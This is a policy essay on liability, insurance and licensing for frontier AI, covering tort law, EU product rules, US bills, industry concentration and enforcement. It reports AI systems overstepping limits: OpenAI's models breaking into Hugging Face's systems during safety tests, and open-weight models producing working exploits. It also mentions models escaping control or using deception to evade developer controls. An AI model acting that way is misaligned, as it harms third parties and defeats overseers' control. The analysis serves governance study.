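Supporters of lawsuits regard FDA approval as a minimum standard. As the Congressional Research Service summarises their case, the FDA depends on what manufacturers tell it, and lawyers can force a company to hand over documents that the agency never saw. Preemption could also protect a company that discovers a problem before the FDA does. Justice Breyer (2009), concurring in *Wyeth v. Levine*, agreed that lawsuits sometimes help the agency to "uncover unknown drug hazards". He added that they may interfere with its choice of warnings, which the FDA could address by issuing a specific regulation.

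Some argue that a jury should not overrule experts who have weighed a product's benefits against its risks, because the jury meets the person the product injured but not the people it helped. They add that companies may face different demands in different states or give up on useful products.

The amputations in Levine's case support the first view, and the history of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, supports the second. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 because of the cost of lawsuits over birth defects. The scientific evidence did not support the claim that the drug caused birth defects, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

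Lawsuits alone have also failed to control a danger. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, caused serious infections and several deaths, and thousands of women sued. The US Supreme Court reported in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* that many people saw the episode as proof that tort law could not manage dangerous devices. The episode helped persuade Congress to require approval for such devices.

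The case for letting lawsuits continue after approval is stronger for AI than it was for Medtronic's catheter. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. A licence based on such a short review would be a poor reason to stop injured people from suing. Congress could still bar lawsuits over the lack of a safeguard where the regulator had specifically considered that safeguard and told the developer not to use it.

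### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $2 billion and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $20 billion to $10 billion. Because the precaution saves society $10 billion and costs $2 billion, a court would probably find a developer negligent for not taking it.

Now suppose the developer can pay at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its expected damages are $2 billion without the precaution (2% of $100 billion) and $1 billion with it. The precaution saves the developer $1 billion but costs $2 billion, so a company that cared only about money would decline. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, even if it is very large. The precaution would be worth buying only if the developer could pay at least $200 billion in damages, or $400 billion if claimants had only an even chance of winning.

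Real companies also care about their reputations, and their staff do not want to cause a catastrophe. But the example assumes that claimants always win, even though their case would be hard to prove. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works badly when companies cannot pay or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that regulation works badly when officials know less than companies do. All of these conditions are plausible for frontier AI, which is a good reason to use both liability and regulation.

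Companies go bankrupt over much smaller sums. A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield, filed for bankruptcy in 1985. The device's victims eventually got a trust of about $2.5 billion, largely because a much richer company bought Robins.

Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. A buyer has since bid just over $32 million for its platform. A verdict as large as the one against Tesla would be more than seven times that bid. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits and leaves claimants to share what remains with other creditors.

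### Insurance

A law could require developers to buy insurance. In the example, an insurer covering $200 billion would expect to pay out $4 billion without the precaution and $2 billion with it. If the premium reflected that difference, the developer would save enough to pay for the precaution. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer. Similarly, the nuclear industry's insurer uses inspection reports from INPO, the utilities' own safety body.

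No insurer sells a policy near that size. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Insurers have little data about AI disasters, and one faulty model could lead thousands of customers to file claims on the same day.

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its policies. A business could therefore discover after an accident that its ordinary liability insurance does not cover harm caused by its chatbot.

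Other insurers sell cover for AI systems. Munich Re has insured their performance since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, and an American start-up called AIUC combines insurance with an audit against its own standard for AI agents. These policies mainly cover ordinary mistakes by systems that businesses use. They could create useful records of what goes wrong, but they are far too small to cover a developer's liability for a catastrophe.

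### The nuclear pool

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance in 1957, when companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because an accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act now requires the owner of a large reactor site to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large commercial reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16.3 billion. Owners pay no more than about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full contributions could take almost seven years.

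The Act also limits the industry's liability to that total, and Congress has promised to consider further help for victims above it. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, and claims have never reached the limit. The damage from a worse accident could easily exceed it. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost several times as much as the whole American pool.

A pool can pay victims more than one company could, but it can also weaken the incentive to be careful. If the six developers that signed the White House accord shared a $100 billion pool equally, the company that caused a disaster would pay only about $17 billion. The $2 billion precaution would then reduce its expected liability by about $170 million.

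Suppose instead that each of the six had to contribute up to $100 billion. The precaution would save them a total of $6 billion, so the other five would have a strong reason to insist on it. They would need a body like INPO that could inspect and pressure a competitor. Even then, the pool would cover only $600 billion of the $1 trillion of harm.

### Making small accidents expensive

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should instead charge a company for the risk of a catastrophe by awarding punitive damages when a similar but smaller accident occurs, because the company could not pay for the catastrophe itself. Weil would not require proof that the company was malicious or reckless. He also supports strict liability and compulsory insurance.

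In the example, the possible harm exceeds what the developer can pay by $900 billion. At a 2% chance, that is $18 billion of expected harm that the developer will never pay for. Suppose the same weakness also has a 20% chance of causing a small accident, and the precaution halves this to 10%. A court could impose $90 billion in punitive damages for the small accident, because 20% of $90 billion is $18 billion. The precaution would then save the developer $9 billion in expected punitive damages and $1 billion in expected ordinary damages. The total of $10 billion equals the precaution's full value to society.

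This depends on a small accident happening first and having the same cause as the catastrophe. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never occurred, and experts disagree enormously about that chance. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the actual harm would rarely be constitutional. If the small accident did $100 million of damage, that guideline would allow about $900 million, or 1% of the $90 billion that Weil's formula requires. The court has sometimes also considered the harm that could have happened, but $90 billion would still be an extraordinary award.

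### Europe's new product liability rules

European law is about to become much clearer than American law on whether AI is a product. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether people install it or use it online, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older models will stay under the old rules unless their developers substantially modify them.

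An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court will presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

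Europe's approach to liability is closer to the American rule for drugs than the one for devices. Complying with the law is a defence only if the compliance itself caused the defect, so a licence would not protect a developer from claims. Breaking a safety rule would make the developer easier to sue. This would let courts usefully support a regulator, though it will help less while the EU's rules for high-risk AI remain postponed.

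The directive does not cap damages, and a company cannot avoid liability to a victim through its terms of service. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the company owes. The family of the hospital patient could therefore have a claim in Europe, but they would have to convince a court that the public was entitled to expect better safeguards against criminals.

The liability rules have large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data, so the hospital could not claim for its own losses. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures someone but not if it only loses a customer's money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. A developer can also avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries can remove this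 defence for some products.

Some governments are also late in writing the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government had still not submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until a country passes such a law, a person there generally cannot use the directive to sue a private company.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over AI when somebody was at fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. Debate revived after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety tests. The product rules would probably not help Hugging Face, because it is a company and OpenAI had not put the models on the market. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that harm during testing has become central to the debate.

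In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and one Green member wanted it to cover testing and development. The centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That Act lets officials fine a developer but does not use the fine to compensate victims.

### American bills that would make suing easier

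Several proposals in Congress would settle questions that American courts have left open. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a company that only used the system could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. Most claims would therefore go to developers, but victims could still sue the company that used the system if the developer went bankrupt.

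Bills from autumn 2026 focus on AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. None of these proposals is law. Democrats are reportedly preparing further bills for January, when they take control of Congress (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

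A Senate draft from September combines liability with something close to licensing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Congress would need to specify whether that override covered ordinary lawsuits for damages. If it did, the bill could remove much of the existing liability while appearing to add more.

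### Should certified developers be safe from lawsuits?

Ball wants to reward developers that volunteer for yearly audits by a private, government-licensed body. Nobody could sue these developers in tort for harm that users caused by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. It would remain liable if a model escaped during testing and harmed people by itself.

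Ball compares AI with the telephone network and electricity supply. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and an AI model has far more possible uses and misuses than a phone. He also expects lawyers to sue whichever company has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on Anthropic's model. If someone used Manus to cause harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if the start-up deserved most of the blame.

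The telephone comparison is weak for a developer that runs the model on its own servers. It can refuse dangerous requests, monitor customers and close accounts, and it may have given the criminal expertise as well as a connection. Ball also points out that the government regulates many of these older industries heavily, whereas his own scheme is voluntary. His argument is stronger for open-weight models. Their developers could always have been safer by keeping the weights private, so courts might hold them liable however careful they were.

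Protecting developers from lawsuits could sometimes lead them to spend more on safety than the threat of lawsuits would. Suppose a user's misuse would cause the $1 trillion disaster discussed earlier. Under ordinary liability, the developer will spend at most $1 billion on the precaution. If a certifier requires the precaution and certification removes all liability, the developer avoids $2 billion in expected damages, so it will spend up to $2 billion. It would then be willing to take a precaution that cost $1.5 billion.

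This works only if the certifier is strict. A lenient one would give the developer the same protection without requiring anything in return, and even the $1 billion incentive would disappear. As a safeguard, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove protection from every developer it had certified, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with low standards. But officials might hesitate to impose such a broad punishment, particularly if most of the industry used the same certifier.

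Ball would also accept a version that fully protected developers only up to a limit, such as $500 million of damage. Above that limit, the protection could end, or a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. This would give victims of a large disaster some chance of compensation. But it would remove liability for smaller harms that a rich developer could easily pay for, which are the harms that the threat of a lawsuit deters best.

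Victims would fare worst under the full protection. After a $1 trillion disaster, ordinary liability might recover $100 billion for them, while certification could leave them with nothing unless they proved gross negligence. Congress adopted a fairer arrangement for vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. It restricted lawsuits but created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates people without proof of fault. Ball cites an estimate that the programme delivers 85% of its money to victims, compared with about half in ordinary tort cases. His outline for AI has no equivalent fund, and adding one would make protection from lawsuits much easier to justify.

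## Is the AI industry concentrated and compliant enough to license?

Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with a few large firms. An agency can get to know six companies well and keep track of what each is developing, but it could not do this for six thousand. Large firms can also afford the staff to run tests and write reports. Carpenter and Ezell admit that their view is unproven, and bank regulators manage to supervise thousands of firms.

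Overlooking a single company could do more harm in AI than in banking. If a small bank that examiners missed fails, it mostly hurts its own customers, but if a developer that regulators missed publishes the weights of a dangerous model, people all over the world can copy it. The total number of AI companies therefore matters less than whether officials can find every company able to build a dangerous model, and whether those companies will comply with the terms of a licence.

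### How many developers are there?

Very few companies have computing power on the largest scale. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates how much the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. Some of these estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

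Few companies could pay for computing on this scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. These totals include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of models it released.

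Revenue is concentrated too. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Far more companies can build a very capable model. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of test results (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It also beat models from Meta, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Counting Alibaba, Z.ai, Amazon and the French company Mistral, about a dozen developers are probably within a year of the frontier. An American agency could keep track of a dozen companies, but it could not send inspectors to the five that are Chinese.

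### Why the leaders stay ahead and others catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that computing power mainly determines who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with less computing power can run fewer experiments, and some discoveries are most useful to whoever can train the largest models. Such a company also struggles to hire. Junior researchers earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

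The leading AI companies may pull further ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. In its deliberately simple illustration, if they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They would need enormous amounts of capital, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) considers finance unlikely to be the first thing that stops them.

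But followers can avoid much of the leaders' spending, because they don't have to repeat the experiments that failed. In 2024, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which worked through a problem at length before answering, and several competitors produced their own within months.

Followers can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model a large number of questions and training their own model to answer in the same way. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5% on a test of hard science questions. A much smaller model from Alibaba scored 62.1% after training on R1's answers, while a tiny one scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several times over, but not tenfold.

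Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude.

A licence that limited who could use a model would make distillation harder, because competitors without access couldn't collect its answers to train their own models. This would be a benefit of the vetting Anthropic already does for Mythos. Protection from distillation would also give the leading developers a commercial reason to support strict access rules, whether or not the model was dangerous.

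### How far behind are open-weight models?

Refusing a licence to a closed model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a closed model on public sale first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several similar comparisons, and AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States have made their own.

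| Measured by | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available | General | 4 months on average |
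| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | General | About 8 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on an online forum, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Private tests may measure the gap better, because developers can't train for questions they have never seen. All the comparisons in the table leave out the leading developers' unreleased models, which are probably further ahead.

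It is unclear whether open models are closing the gap. AISI's latest estimate for hacking is lower than its previous one of 6 to 10 months, but Epoch AI's average for general abilities rose from around three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

On these figures, keeping a dangerous closed model off the market would protect the public for three months to a year, or longer if open-weight developers also held back. This could still be worthwhile if defenders used the time to fix their software. However, open-weight models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. CAISI found that the safeguards on its predecessor, GLM-5.2, did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

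The American voluntary review does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. This example supports their case, but it does not show that defenders gain more than attackers. As one critic in the same article says, a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

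### Can the leading companies comply?

The largest developers could easily afford a licence. Bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $1.141 billion, which would pay for about ten days of Anthropic's computing at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026.

They also have some of the necessary staff. Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had people responsible for documenting how the companies assessed catastrophic risks. By the end of 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published policies for managing severe risks from their models. Under the White House accord, each signatory is due to set up an internal safety team. These teams could grow into something like a drug company's regulatory affairs department, although so far they have mostly dealt with rules their own employers wrote.

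The companies' record of keeping promises is mixed. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. The researchers could give credit only for what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The low score is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check whether companies kept this promise than that companies broke it.

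Other failures are easier to establish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Two months later, xAI missed its own deadline for a finished safety policy. Both companies had the money to do the work on time.

Competition also weakens safety promises. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy allows it to relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, arguing that one company stopping while its competitors carried on would not help anyone. This is a reason to doubt voluntary schemes and one of the better arguments for licensing, because a company can keep an expensive promise more easily if its competitors have to do the same.

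Anthropic took on new legal duties when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It now has to publish audited accounts and quarterly reports, describe the main risks to its business, and quickly disclose any cyberattack that would matter to investors. Shareholders can sue if it misleads them. These rules can give outsiders information they would not otherwise get. When Epoch AI studied AI companies' spending in 2025, it could use the detailed documents MiniMax and Z.ai had published for their stock market listings, but it had to rely on press reports for Anthropic.

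Directors may also have to pay attention to safety. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed Boeing shareholders to sue the company's directors for failing to monitor aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and the directors settled for $237.5 million. Anthropic is also a Delaware company. But these duties exist mainly to protect investors, who may accept a risk that falls mostly on other people. Investors also want the company to grow, and a delayed release could cost them a lot of money.

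### Small developers and companies that use models

A start-up with 20 employees could not afford ten days of Anthropic's spending, or a team to write a long safety case. If it trains its own modest model, the regulator could reasonably exempt it. The harder case is a start-up that takes a powerful open-weight model and improves its ability to hack. Such a start-up may be as dangerous as a large developer but have almost none of the staff needed to assess the danger.

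Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a regulator might also want to approve a business's decision to put a model into a product, because the business can weaken the model's safeguards or connect it to sensitive systems. But the developer may not want to share its evidence about the model with a business that also buys from its rivals.

Drug regulation handles a similar problem by letting a company that makes an ingredient send its confidential manufacturing details directly to the FDA. A drug company that buys the ingredient can then refer to that file in its own application without reading it. An AI developer could likewise file its test results with the regulator, and a hospital or bank using the model would only have to provide evidence about its own product. But a business that downloads a model whose developer has filed nothing would have to test the model itself, pay someone else to test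 it or choose another model.

The AI Now Institute argues that requiring companies to keep good records would be a major improvement on its own, because it would push them to monitor their own work and would give officials evidence to use later. Record-keeping is a sensible first requirement for smaller companies, since it costs much less than a full set of tests.

### Could officials find unlicensed work?

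A company would find it hard to openly sell an unlicensed model in the United States, because it has to tell customers the product exists. Officials would have more trouble with secret training, models companies keep for their own use, and models released abroad.

Training a frontier model takes a lot of chips and electricity, which makes it easier to detect than most software development. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that cloud companies could notice large training runs even if developers did not report them. Only a few suppliers would need to cooperate at first, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models, but it left office without finishing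 the rule.

Outside observers can estimate how many chips a company has without the suppliers' help. Epoch AI does this using power capacity, financial filings and its own analysis of data centres. These methods don't show what the company is doing with the chips.

A training run that reaches California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations can also use only a small share of the world's AI computing power. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, around 32,000 of them could reach the threshold in 90 days. Epoch AI's main estimate of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 16 million H100s, so this run would use 0.2% of it. The five largest American developers probably used less than half of the total, so such a run could take place in many other data centres. Inspectors outside a data centre could not tell from its high power use alone that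 such a run was taking place inside.

Some capable models need far less than this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its overall score was slightly higher than Grok 4's, which xAI had released six months earlier and trained with perhaps 86 times as much computing power. The figure for Grok is speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference. Kimi K2.5 was below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so a regulator that looked only for very large training runs would have missed it.

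The American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China shows how difficult tracking can be. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 restricted AI chips to China the previous year. If all were as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for four of the 90-day training runs at once. The think tank thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, a discouragingly wide range for a physical product that very few companies make.

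Smuggling is harder to police than a domestic AI developer would be, however, because smugglers try to hide from the American government and many are outside its reach. A developer in California has employees who might report violations, suppliers who want to stay in business and executives who don't want to go to prison. Licensing could work quite well for such a company even if officials missed some foreign training runs.

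A model that a developer uses only for its own research is harder to notice because it has no public launch and no customers to complain about it. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and development in 2025, so a large secret project could look like part of its normal work. Officials would need access to the company's internal records, and employees who reported a problem would need legal protection.

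Models released abroad are the hardest to control. An American law could stop cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed Chinese model and banks from using it, but Moonshot could still publish the weights in China. Somebody who wanted them for a crime would probably find a copy. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think it is more urgent for countries to agree on minimum requirements for AI than for medicines.

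Another worry is that developers could move to countries with weaker rules. The history of drug regulation gives some reason for optimism. European countries used to approve drugs on weaker evidence than the United States, but they eventually moved towards the American standard and did not weaken it. China already reviews public chatbots before launch, so it has a system to build on. But it would have to start testing for dangers such as hacking and apply the tests to weights that companies publish, which would mean limiting some of its most successful AI exports.

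### What would concentration cost?

A licensing law could itself make the industry more concentrated. A fixed cost of $100 million would hardly affect OpenAI but would stop most start-ups. A company already selling a model would also benefit from every month a competitor waits for approval. Officials who need advice on what makes a good safety test will probably ask the companies that already have one.

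There is some evidence that this happened in medicine. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also occurred in other countries. In 1990 Lacy Glenn Thomas compared companies of different sizes and found that stricter FDA rules had greatly reduced innovation by small firms. Large firms also became less productive, but they sold more because they had less competition.

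Supporters of AI licensing can reply that frontier AI is already concentrated for other reasons. A company that can't afford a $100 million licence can't afford the computing power to compete with Anthropic either. If the law covers only the most dangerous models, thousands of smaller companies will never have to apply.

This reply is a good one for the most expensive models. It is weaker for the companies a few months behind, which spend much less and put pressure on the leaders' prices. Open-weight developers could suffer most, because they give away their main product yet would have to provide the strongest evidence of safety. A strict rule might be justified for a model that could help somebody cause a catastrophe. Applied more widely, it would take cheap and useful models away from people who had no intention of misusing them.

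Concentration can also make a licence harder to enforce. With only a few developers, officials can watch each one closely, but they may be reluctant to shut one down. If half the country's hospitals and banks depended on a single company's models, revoking its licence could cause a crisis. Bank regulators have the same problem with the largest banks. An AI regulator would need milder penalties it could realistically use, such as blocking one new model while leaving older ones on sale.

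Congress could reduce some of these burdens by basing fees on revenue, paying for tests that small developers could use for free, and setting deadlines for licensing decisions so that newcomers do not wait indefinitely. It could also require the regulator to review its threshold every year. Without that review, a law meant for a few dangerous models would gradually cover hundreds of ordinary ones.

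The companies' own attempts to slow down raise a different competition problem. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

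The subscribers will probably need better evidence than public statements. American courts generally require proof that competitors actually made an agreement, and similar statements or actions are not enough. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

A private agreement to delay new models would be much riskier legally, even if the companies wanted to prevent a disaster. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering work would endanger the public, but the court refused to let it defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A court could reject the same defence from AI companies that agreed to pause.

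A licensing law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. The companies would still need to be careful when they met to discuss technical standards. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about cooperation on AI safety. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but wanted regulators to explain what companies could safely discuss.

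## Must the institutions come before the licensing law?

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, and each would let the government block a dangerous model. The government still has few people who can judge whether a model is dangerous, nobody agrees on who counts as a qualified auditor, and no insurer will cover a catastrophe. Some people want Congress to fill these gaps before it gives anyone a veto. Others reply that the gaps won't be filled until developers need permission to release a model. Some critics would prefer to rely on disclosure, private regulators or existing law instead of licences.

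### Building expertise first

Officials who can't evaluate a model are likely to use a veto badly. When the government forced Claude Fable offline for 18 days in June, the public saw neither a standard nor a test result. An agency can also fall behind. Suppose it can properly review 12 models a year, roughly the rate at which AISI has tested them, but receives 30 applications, counting major updates. After two years, 36 applications are waiting, and a developer who applies then will wait three years. Long before that, officials would come under pressure to approve models without looking closely.

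The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly concludes that a proposed framework for approving releases would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. The framework also relies on private assessors, who would have to start from scratch. The institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent, since they would have only about five frontier labs to cover.

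Carpenter and Ezell expect governments to learn from lighter rules before they try approval regulation. Regulators could use such rules to find out how often a dangerous model passes a given test, which they badly need to know. If every developer had to file its test results and report incidents, officials could check after a few years whether the models that caused trouble had scored differently from the others.

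How much officials learn would depend on what counts as an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with the Great American AI Act, a draft federal law from June 2026. Unlike the state laws, the draft does not require actual harm for an event to count as a "critical safety incident", so officials would hear about more near misses. But it leaves out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which regulators have particularly strong reason to want reported.

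Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms may leave no chance to learn, which seriously weakens their own suggestion. Learning from experience works tolerably well for fraud, because there are many cases and each does limited damage. But if a model escapes human control or helps somebody start a pandemic, the first case could be the catastrophe that the rules were meant to prevent.

Waiting could also go on indefinitely, since opponents of a law can always say that the institutions aren't ready. Congress has little reason to spend heavily on an agency that has no decisions to make. Britain is the best counterexample, because it built up AISI without giving it power over any model release. A government can therefore build expertise without a licensing law if its leaders care enough.

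### Using the law to create demand

Supporters of an early law can point to the drug industry, whose regulatory affairs departments developed in response to the FDA's power. A company that needs permission will pay for tests, which gives evaluators money and access to models, and officials gain experience by reading applications. A legal duty would also make access more dependable. In September the White House kept new American models from AISI for 17 days simply by asking their developers to wait.

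In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, argued that voluntary transparency will keep falling short unless the government sets binding standards and requires independent evaluations. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media as an earlier case in which Congress did nothing and companies regulated themselves.

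But a law can create demand much faster than anyone can meet it. The six companies in the White House accord are due to find auditors by the end of December, and some may settle for poor ones. A licensing law also needs scientific knowledge. In 1938 Congress required safety tests that chemists already knew how to do. If Congress now required proof that a highly capable model will behave as intended, no developer could supply it. Officials would have to refuse every such model or accept paperwork in place of proof.

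Europe passed its AI law first and then had to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards were late. But the code of practice for general-purpose models was ready just before the duties it explains took effect. The code covered a few developers and a few kinds of danger, while the standards had to work for thousands of products. This suggests that passing the law first is more realistic when the law is narrow.

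### A schedule from 2024

*Certified Safe* combines the two approaches by dividing the work into tasks that must start early and tasks that can wait until approval regulation begins. Its licensing process, borrowed from aviation, has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, gives a timeline, estimates how its abilities will develop and shows that agreed security measures are in place. The regulator then authorises the training.
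2. During training, which the regulator monitors, officials list the requirements for release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and officials check the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating the conditions of release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

Tests of AI models go out of date within months, so requirements written for one model during its training can be more current than a general regulation. The developer also learns in advance what it has to prove. But the developer knows far more about the model than the officials do and could talk them into easy requirements, much as Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilot manual.

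*Certified Safe* names three urgent tasks: improving evaluations, specifying when a model is ready for release, and tracking computing power better. Since 2024, evaluations of models' hacking ability have improved greatly, but the American government has not published conditions for release and still does not require cloud companies to report large training runs.

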